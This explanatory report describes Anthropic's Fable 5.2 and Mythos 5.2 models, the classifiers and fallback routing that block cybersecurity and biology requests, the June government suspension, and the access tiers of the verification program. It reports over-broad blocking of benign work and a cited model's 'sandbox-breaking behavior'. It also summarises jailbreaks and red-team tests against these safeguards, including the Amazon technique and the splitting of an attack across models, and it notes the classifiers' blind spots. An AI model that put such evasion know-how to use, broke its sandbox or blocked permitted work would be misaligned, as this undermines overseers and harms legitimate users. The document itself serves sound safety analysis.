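# Restricted access to Claude Mythos 5.2 for cybersecurity and life-science organizations

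## One model, released in two versions

Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are two versions of one AI model, which the San Francisco company Anthropic released on 9 November 2026. The model writes software, works through long scientific and financial tasks, and finds security flaws in computer code. Both versions have the same underlying abilities, but Anthropic allows different uses of each. Safeguards outside the model's core abilities block, reroute or monitor risky requests. Fable 5.2, which is on general sale, has strong safeguards that block high-risk cybersecurity work and most biology research. Mythos 5.2 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic supplies it only to applicants it has vetted.

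Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two routes to Mythos, the restricted version. Security teams apply through the Cyber Verification Program (CVP), and biomedical researchers apply through the Life Sciences Verification Program. Fable requires no application. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, it is available to subscribers on the Pro, Max, Ultra, Team and Enterprise plans, and to developers through Anthropic's platform or the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds. When Fable's safeguards flag a request, a less capable Claude model usually answers instead.

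The two versions differ little outside the blocked subjects, as one pair of test scores shows. On Terminal-Bench-Science, which tests AI agents on scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* attributes such gaps to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervene.

Both versions cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, so price plays no part in deciding who gets Mythos. Input is what the user sends, and output is what the model writes. A token is a fragment of text, on average a little shorter than an English word. If a team has the model read a million tokens of code and write 50,000 tokens of findings, it pays $8 for the input and $2 for the output, or $10 in total. The same job cost $12.50 at version 5.1's rates of $10 and $50. An optional fast mode produces text up to 2.5 times as fast for twice the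 price.

### Vulnerabilities, exploits and dual use

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use. Suppose a hospital's website shows each patient a test result at an address that ends in a number, say 1041. The program checks that the visitor has logged in, but not that result 1041 belongs to that visitor. Anyone with an account can change the number to 1042 and read a stranger's result.

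An exploit is working code, or a method, that takes advantage of a vulnerability. Here it would be a script of a few lines that steps through every number and saves each page. The repair, called a patch, would be one added check that compares the owner of the result with the person asking for it. The defender who writes the patch and the thief who writes the script start from the same discovery, which either could have made by asking an AI model to look for missing checks in the code.

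"Dual use" describes knowledge or skill that can serve both protection and harm. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) gives dual use as the reason the company's generally available models block most cybersecurity work. A request to find a flaw often doesn't show what the person will do with the answer. Biology has the same problem. In its June launch post for the first Fable model, Anthropic described a test in which its models predicted how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. This skill helps researchers who use harmless viruses to deliver gene therapies, but it could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

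If the flaw is in a product that many hospitals run, the finder would normally report it to the maker, and it may then receive an entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. The catalogue and its entries are both called CVE, for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures. Each entry has a number so that people know they are discussing the same flaw. Hospitals learn from the publication that they need to update, but attackers also learn where to look, and many organizations take days or weeks to install an update. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* cites an Anthropic test in which Mythos needed 31 minutes to write an exploit for an already disclosed flaw in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system.

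A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not yet know about, so no patch exists. An exploit chain combines several weaknesses, each of which may look minor, into one serious attack. For example, an intruder might get into a hospital's systems by collecting staff usernames from one page and guessing their passwords on a login form that allows unlimited attempts. Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026) points out that teams can miss such combinations when they check code one service at a time.

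### April to June: a restricted model, then a public one

The split goes back to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. Staff had been using an early version since 24 February. In tests, the model found and exploited zero-days in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic explained in the model's *System Card* (2026), its report on the model's tests, risks and safeguards, that it would keep the model off general sale, largely because of these skills. Anthropic adds in a footnote that its formal policy on catastrophic risks, the Responsible Scaling Policy, did not require this decision. Government organizations were among the outside testers, but Anthropic presents the decision to withhold the model as its own.

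At first, only a small group of organizations that maintain important software could use Mythos Preview, and only for cybersecurity, under an arrangement Anthropic called Project Glasswing. Anthropic later extended the project to about 150 more organizations in over fifteen countries. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reported that about 200 firms had access by early June, including Apple, Google, Cisco, Nvidia and Microsoft. Everyone else could use only weaker Claude models.

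On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to all users and gave Mythos 5 to those who already had Mythos Preview. As with the 5.2 pair, both were versions of the same underlying model. Anthropic judged Mythos 5 to be comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger, at less than half the price, so the larger change was in the safeguards. The company had built new classifiers, automated filters that judge whether a request or answer falls in a blocked category. Less than three months earlier, it had judged the technology too risky for general release. In an interview for *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026), Dianne Na Penn, an Anthropic product executive, attributed the timing to growing confidence in these safeguards.

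Anthropic described the deployment of Mythos 5 as a collaboration with the US government and planned to widen access "in consultation with" it. The company had also been working with several federal offices as they prepared an executive order on advanced AI, which was issued on 2 June. None of this made clear who would decide if Anthropic and the government disagreed.

### The June suspension

At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, three days after the launch, Anthropic received a government letter that barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban applied both inside and outside the United States and included Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic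 Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The directive used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive goods and technology to foreigners. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described it as the first known American use of export-control powers of this kind.

The order did not forbid Americans to use the models, but Anthropic switched both off for everyone because it had no reliable way to check a user's nationality on the spot. Its other models stayed available. The restricted program did not stop altogether, because some Glasswing organizations kept the older Mythos Preview, according to a Techzine report citing Bloomberg.

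The letter gave no details of the security concern. According to Anthropic's later account, Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. By wording requests in a certain way, they got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities that its safeguards should have kept it from discussing, and in one case to write code that demonstrated an exploit. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model Anthropic tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstration, which would mean that the jailbreak gave attackers no new capability.

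This is a developer's test of its own product, and the government did not set out its evidence in the letter. But Anthropic made a specific claim, naming the models it had compared, including some from competitors, and it had reviewed the report with both Amazon and the government. Anthropic also argued that no developer can yet prevent every jailbreak, and that a general standard of recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would stop nearly all releases of advanced models. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but objected that this order had not come through a transparent process set out in law.

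Access came back in two steps. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that "certain trusted partners" could have Mythos 5 again. The partners were US organizations that operate or defend critical infrastructure. Their staff who were not US nationals could use the model too, as could Anthropic's foreign employees, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic gets US approval to bring back Claude Mythos 5*. Lutnick also wrote that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on protocols and standards for releases, as quoted in Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model*.

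Fable 5 stayed off for several more days, so the version with fewer safeguards returned first. This order makes sense if officials trusted a short list of known users more than filters on a model open to the public. Wingrove and Metz similarly read the continued block on Fable as a sign that the government remained wary of broad availability, even with Anthropic's limits in place.

The government lifted the export controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic had by then trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, judged both extraordinarily strong.

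Access to Mythos 5 was restored less completely. On 30 June, only some US organizations had it back, and Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over the other Glasswing partners, American and foreign. A one-line update the next day announced that access to both models was restored, but didn't mention the foreign partners. The export controls had already ended, so the June order was no longer the legal basis for this coordination with the government. Anthropic gave no other legal basis, and the coordination may have been voluntary.

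Anthropic also promised to let designated government partners test any future model that materially advances the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with its safeguards, before a broad release. It did not say that these partners could block a release.

### August to November: wider access to Mythos

Anthropic next widened access on 21 August, when it began running Claude Security, its code-scanning product, on Mythos 5 for customers with Enterprise plans. A customer points the product at code it owns and gets back a list of vulnerabilities with suggested patches, but cannot converse with the model through it or ask for an exploit. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) justifies the step on the ground that the greatest risk arises when a malicious user can steer a model directly. The company was also preparing to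 place Mythos 5 inside other firms' security products on the same principle. Direct access still ran through Glasswing, which Anthropic was expanding with the US government, with a focus on those who protect critical infrastructure and meet strict security requirements.

Version 5.1 followed on 1 September. Anthropic put Fable 5.1 on general sale and released Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). The base price stayed the same, but Anthropic now charged 75% less for having the model refer back to material it had already processed, a cut that matters most to customers who run long automated tasks.

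Mythos 5.1 may at first have been open only to US organizations, but the evidence for this is weak. Anthropic describes the model's first users as "a small set of vetted organizations" without giving their nationality, and the Axios report does not mention it either. The documented US-only stage belongs to Mythos 5, in the last days of June. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026), published in September, says that Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had no part in the evaluations before release, for the first time with an Anthropic model. Leaving out a foreign government's testers does not show that Anthropic also refused foreign customers.

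On 6 October Anthropic replaced its two access schemes with a single expanded CVP. One of the two, Glasswing, had supplied Mythos models by invitation to organizations that secure the most critical software. The other, the older form of the CVP, had let vetted security professionals use Opus and Sonnet, Anthropic's less powerful model lines, with reduced safeguards. The expanded CVP had three levels of access, all of which included Mythos 5.1 and the newest Opus and Sonnet models. Security teams could now apply for Mythos without a Glasswing invitation.

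The new program also covered future models, so the 9 November release needed no new scheme. Approved security teams could move to Mythos 5.2 under the previous month's arrangements, researchers could apply through the life-sciences program, and Claude Security switched to the new model. Only the model and its price changed. Anthropic reduces particular safeguards for particular users, and permission for security work does not include permission for biology. Gangwar (2026) therefore goes too far in writing, in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics*, that Mythos 5.2 does not have Fable's cybersecurity and biology safeguards.

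The government's part in these last two steps is less visible than in June. Applications go to Anthropic, which describes the verification programs as its own. Anthropic promised officials early access, so they probably tested Mythos 5.2 before its release if they considered it a material advance. Such a test would still involve the government less than the written approval that Mythos 5 needed in June, and there is no sign of a comparable letter for Mythos 5.1 or 5.2.

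On 30 November Anthropic also opened Mythos 5.2 to verified US public-sector security teams through AWS GovCloud, a separate region of Amazon's cloud for sensitive government work. It was the first region where approved customers could use a Mythos model on material subject to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, the US export rules for defense technology. An agency's account owner or administrator has to apply through the CVP, as a private company would.

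## How Fable 5.2 blocks cybersecurity and biology requests

Anyone can use Fable 5.2 without a verification program, so its safeguards have to evaluate a request mostly from the conversation itself. Suppose a developer at the hospital with the leaky results page asks Fable to search the website's code for missing checks. Fable answers, because Anthropic lets all users search their own source code for flaws. The developer then asks for a script that downloads every patient's result, to show managers how serious the flaw is. The safeguards should stop Fable from writing that script because it is an exploit.

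In most Claude applications, a blocked request goes automatically to a less capable Claude model, called the fallback model. According to Anthropic's product page, cybersecurity requests go to Opus 4.8 and biology requests to Opus 5. When Anthropic announced the return of Fable 5 at the end of June, it promised to notify users whenever Fable blocked a request, so the developer would see a notice and then a reply from Opus 4.8. That reply may still be a refusal, because the Opus models have their own cybersecurity safeguards.

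Companies that use Fable in their own software through an application programming interface (API) have to set up the switch themselves with Anthropic's Fallback API. Otherwise, an agent working overnight could stop at a blocked step without anyone noticing.

### Two stages of screening

As a model processes text, it computes large sets of numbers, called activations, which carry information about what the text means. A probe is a small program that recognizes patterns in these numbers. Fable's probe checks all traffic and passes on whatever seems to concern cybersecurity to a classifier, which is a separate language model. The system uses both results to decide whether to block or allow the exchange.

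Both of the developer's requests concern security, so the probe would probably flag both, and the classifier would have to tell them apart. Checking every exchange with a second language model would be slow and expensive, whereas a probe reuses numbers that Fable has already computed. But if the probe misses a dangerous exchange, the classifier never checks it.

SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* described these two stages in June, based on the Fable 5 system card. Anthropic described them again in September in the system card for version 5.1. Fable 5.2 probably works the same way. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that classifiers still block requests and that Opus 4.8 is still the fallback for cybersecurity. Classifiers also block biology requests, though not necessarily in the same two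 stages.

To train the cybersecurity classifiers, Anthropic collected exchanges that broke its rules and altered them to resemble the jailbreaks that worried it most. It then added attacks generated by automated red teamers, which are AI systems that act as attackers. Long tasks in which the model works as an agent made up much of the training data, because Anthropic considers these the main route to widespread abuse. The classifiers check what Fable writes as well as what the user asks, so they can block a response even when the question looks harmless.

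Anthropic also trains the model to decline dangerous requests, and it reviews past use for signs of misuse. Training can't explain the difference between Fable and Mythos, however, because the two have identical weights, the numbers a model learns in training.

### What Fable answers and what it blocks

In cybersecurity, Anthropic aims to block work involving skills that help attackers more than defenders. Under its policy, Fable is meant to block prohibited uses and high-risk dual-use work and to allow benign work.

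Fable blocks penetration testing, in which a security team attacks a system with the owner's permission to find its weak points. It also blocks exploit generation. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), a help page updated in October, lists security work that remains open to all users of the company's general models: reviewing code for security, identifying the threats a system faces, patching known problems, looking for vulnerabilities in their own source code, and sorting security alerts by urgency. Anthropic also warns there that its classifiers may interrupt malware analysis and exploit validation (checking that an exploit works).

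The rule for vulnerability searches depends on whether the program is in source code or binary form. Source code is the text that programmers write, and a compiler turns it into a binary, the file of machine instructions that customers usually receive. A software company has the source code of its own products, while an outsider trying to break in often has only the binary, so Fable 5.1 allowed searches in source code and blocked them in binaries. Anthropic admits that some people have innocent reasons to search a binary. The rule can also allow attackers' searches, because anyone can download the source code of open-source programs, which many companies depend on.

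The source-code rule was a considerable change from June, when Amazon's researchers needed a jailbreak to get Fable 5 to identify vulnerabilities, and the government imposed export controls after learning of it. By September, Fable 5.1 would do similar work on source code for anyone. Anthropic's own tests give some support for allowing vulnerability searches while blocking exploits. Without safeguards, Mythos 5.1 found flaws in open-source software in 78.7% of trials, about as often as Opus 5 (79.4%), but it reached the top grade for developing an exploit on 17 targets, compared with 4 for Opus 5. Letting Fable write exploits would therefore have added much more to what Opus 5 already offered the public than letting it search for flaws, which added little.

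Biology rules are stricter, and Fable 5.2 still blocks most research tasks. The rules were even stricter when Fable 5 came out in June. Mowshowitz complained in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that a "sometimes comically" broad range of biology questions sent users to Opus 4.8, then the fallback for biology too. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Anthropic cut biology blocks by about 85% in August but still barred dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology. Since Fable still blocks most biology research, many of the blocks removed in August were probably on ordinary questions.

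According to Anthropic's system card for Fable 5, an Opus model took over certain requests about developing advanced language models, in addition to those about cybersecurity and biology.

### The safety margin

A classifier can't determine with certainty whether a request is harmful, so Anthropic has to choose how much doubt is enough to block one. It deliberately sets the classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, and calls these extra blocks a safety margin. A request has to look very clearly safe to get through. If an attacker finds wording that gets slightly past the filter, the model's response will probably fall within the margin, where little harm is possible.

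Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. It expected this to frustrate users, but did it so that it could offer the model's other abilities widely. Fable 5.1 blocked fewer harmless requests than Fable 5 had at launch, but its safeguards still triggered more readily than those of Opus 5.

Because of the margin, the classifiers can block a task that the policy treats as benign if it looks too much like an attack. Malware analysis is one example. SecurityBrief UK, describing Anthropic's policy for Fable 5, lists malware reverse engineering (taking a finished program apart to learn how it works) as benign, along with secure coding, debugging, patching, incident response and security training. Yet Anthropic's October help page warns that the classifiers may interrupt malware analysis.

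### Fewer blocks in version 5.2

Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, according to Anthropic figures reported by Pogorelec. Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. The testing covered the Claude website, Claude Code (for programming) and Cowork (for office tasks).

These percentages suggest that about three quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks concerned cybersecurity, if cybersecurity and biology accounted for nearly all of them. Out of every 100 blocks, a 60% cut would reduce 75 cybersecurity blocks to 30, and a 40% cut would reduce 25 biology blocks to 15. The total would be 45, which matches the reported fall of 55%.

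A fall in blocks can mean that the filter raises fewer false alarms or that it misses more harmful requests. For example, if 20 of 1,000 cybersecurity requests are harmful, an old filter might block 100 requests, including all 20 harmful ones, and a new filter might block 40, a fall of 60%. If those 40 include all 20 harmful requests, false alarms have dropped from 80 to 20 with no loss of protection. If they include only 8 harmful requests, the new filter misses 12, and the fall in blocks is still 60%. Blocks would also fall if Anthropic changed its policy to allow more work, as it did for source code in version 5.1, or if people asked about other things.

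To tell these cases apart, testers need requests already sorted into harmful and harmless. They run both versions of the filter on the same requests and measure the share of harmful requests each version catches (recall) and the share of harmless requests it blocks (the false-positive rate). They also need people or programs that try to get past the filter, because real attackers adapt their requests when the filter blocks them.

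Anthropic ran tests of all these kinds on Fable 5.1. The classifiers got the top score on a set of harmful cybersecurity exchanges, so this test can't measure further improvement, but repeating it on Fable 5.2 would reveal a serious decline. To measure false alarms, Anthropic sampled real cybersecurity sessions from Opus 4.7 and 4.8 and used a language model to pick out the purely defensive ones. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5, but more than Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. This result depends on which sessions the language model classified as defensive, and a security professional may have classified them differently.

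Outsiders can measure how often the classifier blocks harmless requests. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* did this for Fable 5 with multiple-choice questions from a range of academic subjects, using Opus 4.8 for comparison. The test is easy to repeat, which matters because Anthropic can retune a classifier on its servers without changing the model. However, the test includes no harmful requests, so it can't show whether the classifier has become worse at blocking them, and exam questions don't represent professional security work well.

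Anthropic states that Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as 5.1's. If so, most of the drop in blocks comes from fewer false alarms or from work that Anthropic now permits. The block counts are consistent with this but can't prove it.

### Attempts to get past the safeguards

To test Fable 5.1, Anthropic used an AI model without safeguards as the attacker. The attacker could send Fable up to 400 messages per session, see when the classifiers blocked it, and return to an earlier point to try something else. Each session had a concrete goal, such as taking over a test system, and a program checked whether the attack had worked. Fable 5.1 resisted the attacks about as well as Fable 5. Running the same test on version 5.2 would provide direct evidence about Anthropic's robustness statement.

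Anthropic also hired outside testers. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests trying to get Fable 5.1 to reproduce exploits for publicly documented vulnerabilities. It got no complete exploit from Fable alone, but in four sessions testers obtained one by combining individually harmless-looking material from Fable with critical steps from a less capable model. 10a Labs tried more than 6,700 prompts and got nothing that an attacker could use as a weapon. Gray Swan used an automated attacker to seek answers to 200 harmful or dual-use questions and got useful answers to two.

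The companies' results suggest that defeating the filters takes skill and patience, but determined criminals can spend far more than 74 hours. Anthropic expects some jailbreaks to succeed, so it concentrates on how severe each one is. It has been drafting a common severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, which runs from CJS-0 to CJS-4, according to SecurityBrief UK. A jailbreak's score depends on how far it takes attackers beyond the tools they already have, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others can find it. By September Anthropic had no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Fable 5.1. It had also invited security researchers to report any they found in Fable 5.

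The fallback model may be easier to attack than Fable. *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, a software blogger's post (paddo, 2026), reports that every successful break in Anthropic's own attack tests of Fable 5.1 ran on the fallback model. This is less damaging than it sounds, because the cybersecurity safeguards are meant only to keep Fable's extra abilities from attackers. An attacker who gets past Opus 4.8's defenses gets the help of Opus 4.8, which was already generally available.

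### The cost to legitimate users

Outside the restricted subjects, the safeguards now barely reduce Fable's performance on at least one benchmark, Terminal-Bench-Science, where Fable 5.2 scored 0.7 percentage points below Mythos 5.2. The gap doesn't measure how often the safeguards were triggered, because an Opus model may have taken over a task and completed it. A difference this small could also be partly due to chance.

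Fable 5.1 had a larger gap on a different test, Terminal-Bench, in which agents complete tasks through a computer's command line. Paddo reports that Fable scored 5.1 percentage points below Mythos because the cybersecurity safeguards intervened, even though the tasks were unrelated to cybersecurity. Since the two tests use different tasks, the smaller gap in November does not by itself prove that the filters improved.

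The loss is much greater in cybersecurity, as Anthropic intended. The classifiers triggered so consistently in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests that Fable 5.1 performed almost exactly like Opus 4.8. A security team that pays for Fable therefore gets little advantage over Opus 4.8 on the kinds of work the classifiers block.

Fable 5 drew the loudest complaints about blocked routine work. When it returned in July, users insisted that it had become less intelligent. According to paddo, an outside benchmarking group showed within a day that the model was unchanged and that a classifier was "quietly" handing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. Anthropic had warned on 30 June that the classifier it built to stop the Amazon technique would raise more false alarms, but this was of limited use to programmers, who could not predict which debugging requests would look suspicious.

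Anthropic has responded by narrowing the filters with each version while keeping a wide margin. Fable 5.1 triggered less often on secure coding, patching known flaws and responding to attacks, and Fable 5.2 cut cybersecurity blocks further. The July complaints therefore don't describe Fable 5.2. Professionals whose work the filters still interrupt can apply to the verification programs for adjusted safeguards.

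### Data retention

Misuse sometimes shows only across many exchanges, as the Trajectory Labs sessions suggest, so Anthropic needs a record to look for it afterwards. By default, Fable customers must let the company keep their data for 30 days for safety monitoring. Vetted security users must also accept data retention. In a June review, Mowshowitz called Fable 5 the best model available but named the retention requirement as one of a few reservations about it.

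Retention is a problem for organizations such as hospitals, banks and law firms, which may have promised their own clients that no outside company will store their data. Some of them buy AI services under zero data retention (ZDR), which means the provider does not keep prompts or responses after processing them. Anthropic plans to solve this problem with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS). The customer will store the prompts and responses in infrastructure it controls, and automated safety monitoring will run on them there.

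EFS was not yet available when Fable 5.2 came out, so eligible customers can keep using Fable 5.2 under ZDR for now and add the monitoring later. The classifiers can still block their requests as they arrive, but until EFS is in place, Anthropic has no stored conversations from these customers to check for misuse that the classifiers missed.

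## Who can use Mythos 5.2 for security work

The CVP loosens the cybersecurity safeguards on Mythos 5.2, Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 for the security professionals it approves. It does not cover Fable, so members using Fable have to switch models to benefit. How far the safeguards loosen depends on the level of access Anthropic grants. Two approved customers can ask Mythos 5.2 for the same exploit and get different results because the filters around the model differ.

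### The three tiers

Anthropic calls the levels Defense Access, Red Team Access and Specialized Access. A red team simulates attacks on its own organization or a client to test the defenses. The table sets out the terms on Anthropic's current help page. MFA stands for multi-factor authentication, a login that requires a second proof of identity besides the password. An API key is a secret code that a company's software sends to identify itself when it uses the model.

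| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Organizations and individuals | Organizations only: testing firms and in-house red teams | Organizations only: teams with authority to test critical systems |
| Work it unblocks | Security operations, incident response, malware analysis, building attack detection, ranking and validating vulnerabilities | Authorized penetration testing and red teaming, imitating known attackers, developing exploits and other offensive tools | Authorized attack tests on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
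| What stays blocked | Penetration testing, exploit development and the work of the Specialized tier | Attack tests on critical infrastructure, the most severe techniques | Activities that Anthropic prohibits in every tier |
| Identity checks | Photo ID and possibly a live selfie; organizations add their legal name, address and registration number | As for Defense, plus evidence of security testing work | As for Defense, plus proof of authority to test and a review with the US government |
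| Security controls | MFA; API keys replaced at least every seven days; stricter rules from 15 December 2026 | Phishing-resistant MFA, company-domain accounts, organization-controlled devices, limits on outbound network traffic, background checks | As for Red Team, plus single sign-on and managed devices with malware protection |
| Anthropic plans | Pro, Max, Ultra, Team, Enterprise, API | Enterprise, API | Enterprise, API |
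| Other platforms | Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds (Amazon Bedrock with restrictions); some outside apps built on Claude | Same as Defense | Same clouds, but no outside apps |
| Maximum users | No default limit; an individual's access covers one person | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer because of demand | None |

In every tier, Anthropic prohibits mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (which overload a system until it stops working), physical damage, extortion and election interference. It also prohibits any request with a stated malicious purpose. The biology safeguards stay in place for all members. Membership reduces interruptions, but Anthropic warns that the classifiers will sometimes block work that a member's tier allows.

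Individuals can apply for Defense Access on their own, including independent researchers, volunteers who maintain open-source software, and bug bounty hunters, who earn rewards by reporting flaws to companies. Only the Red Team and Specialized tiers exclude individuals. Descriptions of Mythos often leave individuals out, and Anthropic's product page says the model is available to "vetted organizations". A Pro subscription is enough, although Pro subscribers must buy usage credits to run Mythos. On the Max and Ultra plans, Mythos and Fable together can use up to half of the weekly allowance.

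Defense Access and Red Team Access are hard to separate in practice because validating a vulnerability often means exploiting it a little. At the hospital with the leaky results page, a security team with Defense Access could probably have Mythos confirm the flaw by opening one test record from the wrong account. A script that downloads every patient's results looks more like exploit development, which falls under Red Team Access. Anthropic gives no precise rule for cases in between, so members will learn the boundary partly by seeing what the classifiers block.

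Members of Project Glasswing, the earlier invitation-only program, move to Specialized Access, the least restricted tier, and need no new approval for current models, according to the October version of Anthropic's help page. New applicants must show that they have authority to test systems such as power grids and explain why Red Team Access is not enough. Glasswing members entered without meeting this test. Some do work of that kind, but others are software companies that Anthropic invited because many people depend on their products.

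### From application to access

If the hospital has an Enterprise plan and wants Defense Access, one owner of its account applies for the whole organization, and other staff should not apply separately. The owner has to apply from the account that needs access, because approval doesn't extend to other accounts. If the hospital also has an account on Claude Console, Anthropic's site for developers, that account counts as a separate organization and needs its own application.

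The owner signs in to Anthropic's Verification Portal, selects the CVP and verifies the hospital as a business. The owner then chooses a tier, describes the team's security work, confirms that the hospital has the necessary security controls and accepts the terms. Anthropic prefers evidence that it can check independently, such as an entry in a public registry. A LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. The owner can't edit or cancel the application after submitting it.

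Anthropic aims to answer by email within two days. An organization that applies for a higher tier but qualifies for a lower one can use the lower tier during the review. In October Anthropic aimed to decide every application within seven business days, so Defense applicants now wait less and Red Team applicants wait longer.

Even after approval, no one at the hospital can use Mythos until the owner creates a custom role in the account settings, assigns groups of staff to it, and attaches the permission Anthropic has issued. Staff who have only a built-in role don't have access, which is easy to overlook. If a colleague with the right role is still blocked, their work may fall outside what the tier allows.

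On Claude Console, an administrator instead assigns the permission to a workspace, a separate area with its own members and settings. The default workspace doesn't qualify, so the administrator usually creates a new one and adds only the people who need access. Anthropic's *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console* explains that the program covers only API traffic from workspaces that meet its requirements. The Console marks any workspace that doesn't meet a requirement and shows what to fix.

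Larger companies can run out of seats sooner than they expect because, in the two higher tiers, every administrator of a Console organization takes up a seat, even one who never uses Mythos. A company with 20 administrators and Specialized Access therefore has only five seats left for its testers. If it adds a sixth tester, all its workspaces lose CVP access until it is back within the limit.

On Team plans, access turns on automatically for every user, and the administrator can't restrict it to the security staff. Anthropic advises treating a CVP permission like any other privileged access and not giving it to people outside security and related work. An organization that wants to follow this advice needs an Enterprise plan or a Console account.

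Customers who use Claude through a cloud provider must also prove that they control their cloud account, usually by running a command that the portal supplies. After approval, they wait about five business days for Mythos. Those with a committed contract must complete a short form and accept a private offer in the cloud provider's marketplace.

### Login security and the December deadline

Vetting protects little if a criminal can steal an approved user's login. Criminals usually do this by phishing. The victim types a password and a one-time code into a fake website, and the thief enters both on the real one within seconds. Phishing-resistant MFA prevents this with a physical security key or a passkey, which responds only to the real site's address. Red Team and Specialized members must already use it. Defense members must use it from 15 December 2026, the date given in both the October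 and current versions of Anthropic's help page.

API keys for Defense Access end on the same day. A key works for whoever holds it, and programmers sometimes leave keys in shared code by accident. Until then, Defense members may use keys that expire within seven days, which limits how long a thief can use one. Anthropic recommends that members switch to Workload Identity Federation, in which a program proves its identity through the cloud service it runs on and receives a temporary pass, so there is no permanent secret to steal.

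Anthropic's instructions on API keys are not fully consistent. The application requirements allow the Red Team and Specialized tiers to use keys that they replace every seven days, but the Console setup steps for those tiers include turning keys off. For Defense Access after 15 December, the requirements rule out "static or long-lived" keys, but the setup steps rule out all keys. A team that uses no keys satisfies both versions.

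Anthropic enforces some of these conditions through the Console, which checks the API-key settings and counts the seats. For background checks and control of devices, Anthropic relies on organizations to attest that they comply, so a careless or dishonest member could have weaker protection than it claims.

### Data retention

CVP members must accept the same 30-day data retention as Fable customers. The main exception is for organizations that already have a data retention exemption for Fable or Mythos. They can use every model in the program under zero data retention, but only for work on their own systems.

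Members are still waiting for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the planned alternative to storage by Anthropic. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) described the plan in September. The delay matters most on Amazon Bedrock, a service through which companies run AI models from several developers. The CVP normally requires Anthropic's staff to review conversations that its automated monitoring has flagged, but Bedrock doesn't yet allow this. For now, Anthropic admits Bedrock customers only if they have a retention exemption. Those without one can ask their account team for it or use Claude Platform on AWS, a separate service that offers all three tiers.

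### Refusal and withdrawal

Anthropic's October help page lists the main considerations in deciding who gets access. The company may turn down organizations whose main business is not defensive, or whose identity and work it can't confirm. It also considers the laws where an organization operates and the risk that someone could divert the model to other uses or force the organization to hand over access. A company in a country whose government can demand such access would presumably have difficulty qualifying, even if it does honest security work.

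Anthropic is also more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because they may pass on what they develop. A company that sells phone-hacking tools to police could fail to qualify for this reason and because its business is not defensive. Requirements get stricter with each tier. For Specialized Access, Anthropic reviews every organization together with the US government. It says the two are working to make more organizations eligible, in the United States and abroad. Anthropic does not name the government office involved or say whether that office can veto an applicant.

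Rejected applicants keep access to the generally available models and can reapply after seven days. Anthropic may later narrow or withdraw access at its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies, such as serving clients without separate approval. In June, Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) described selective access as a new center of power in the industry, partly because of this kind of discretion.

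### Three cases

Suppose a hospital employee opens an email attachment and files on several computers become unreadable. The security team wants to use Mythos to take the malicious program apart, find out which servers it contacts, and write rules that detect it on other machines. This work falls under Defense Access, so the team needs no record of offensive testing, and every member can have access. An independent researcher who studies the same malware at home could apply with a passport and a phone. The hospital team would need Red Team Access to build a working attack and see which other hospital systems are vulnerable to the same method.

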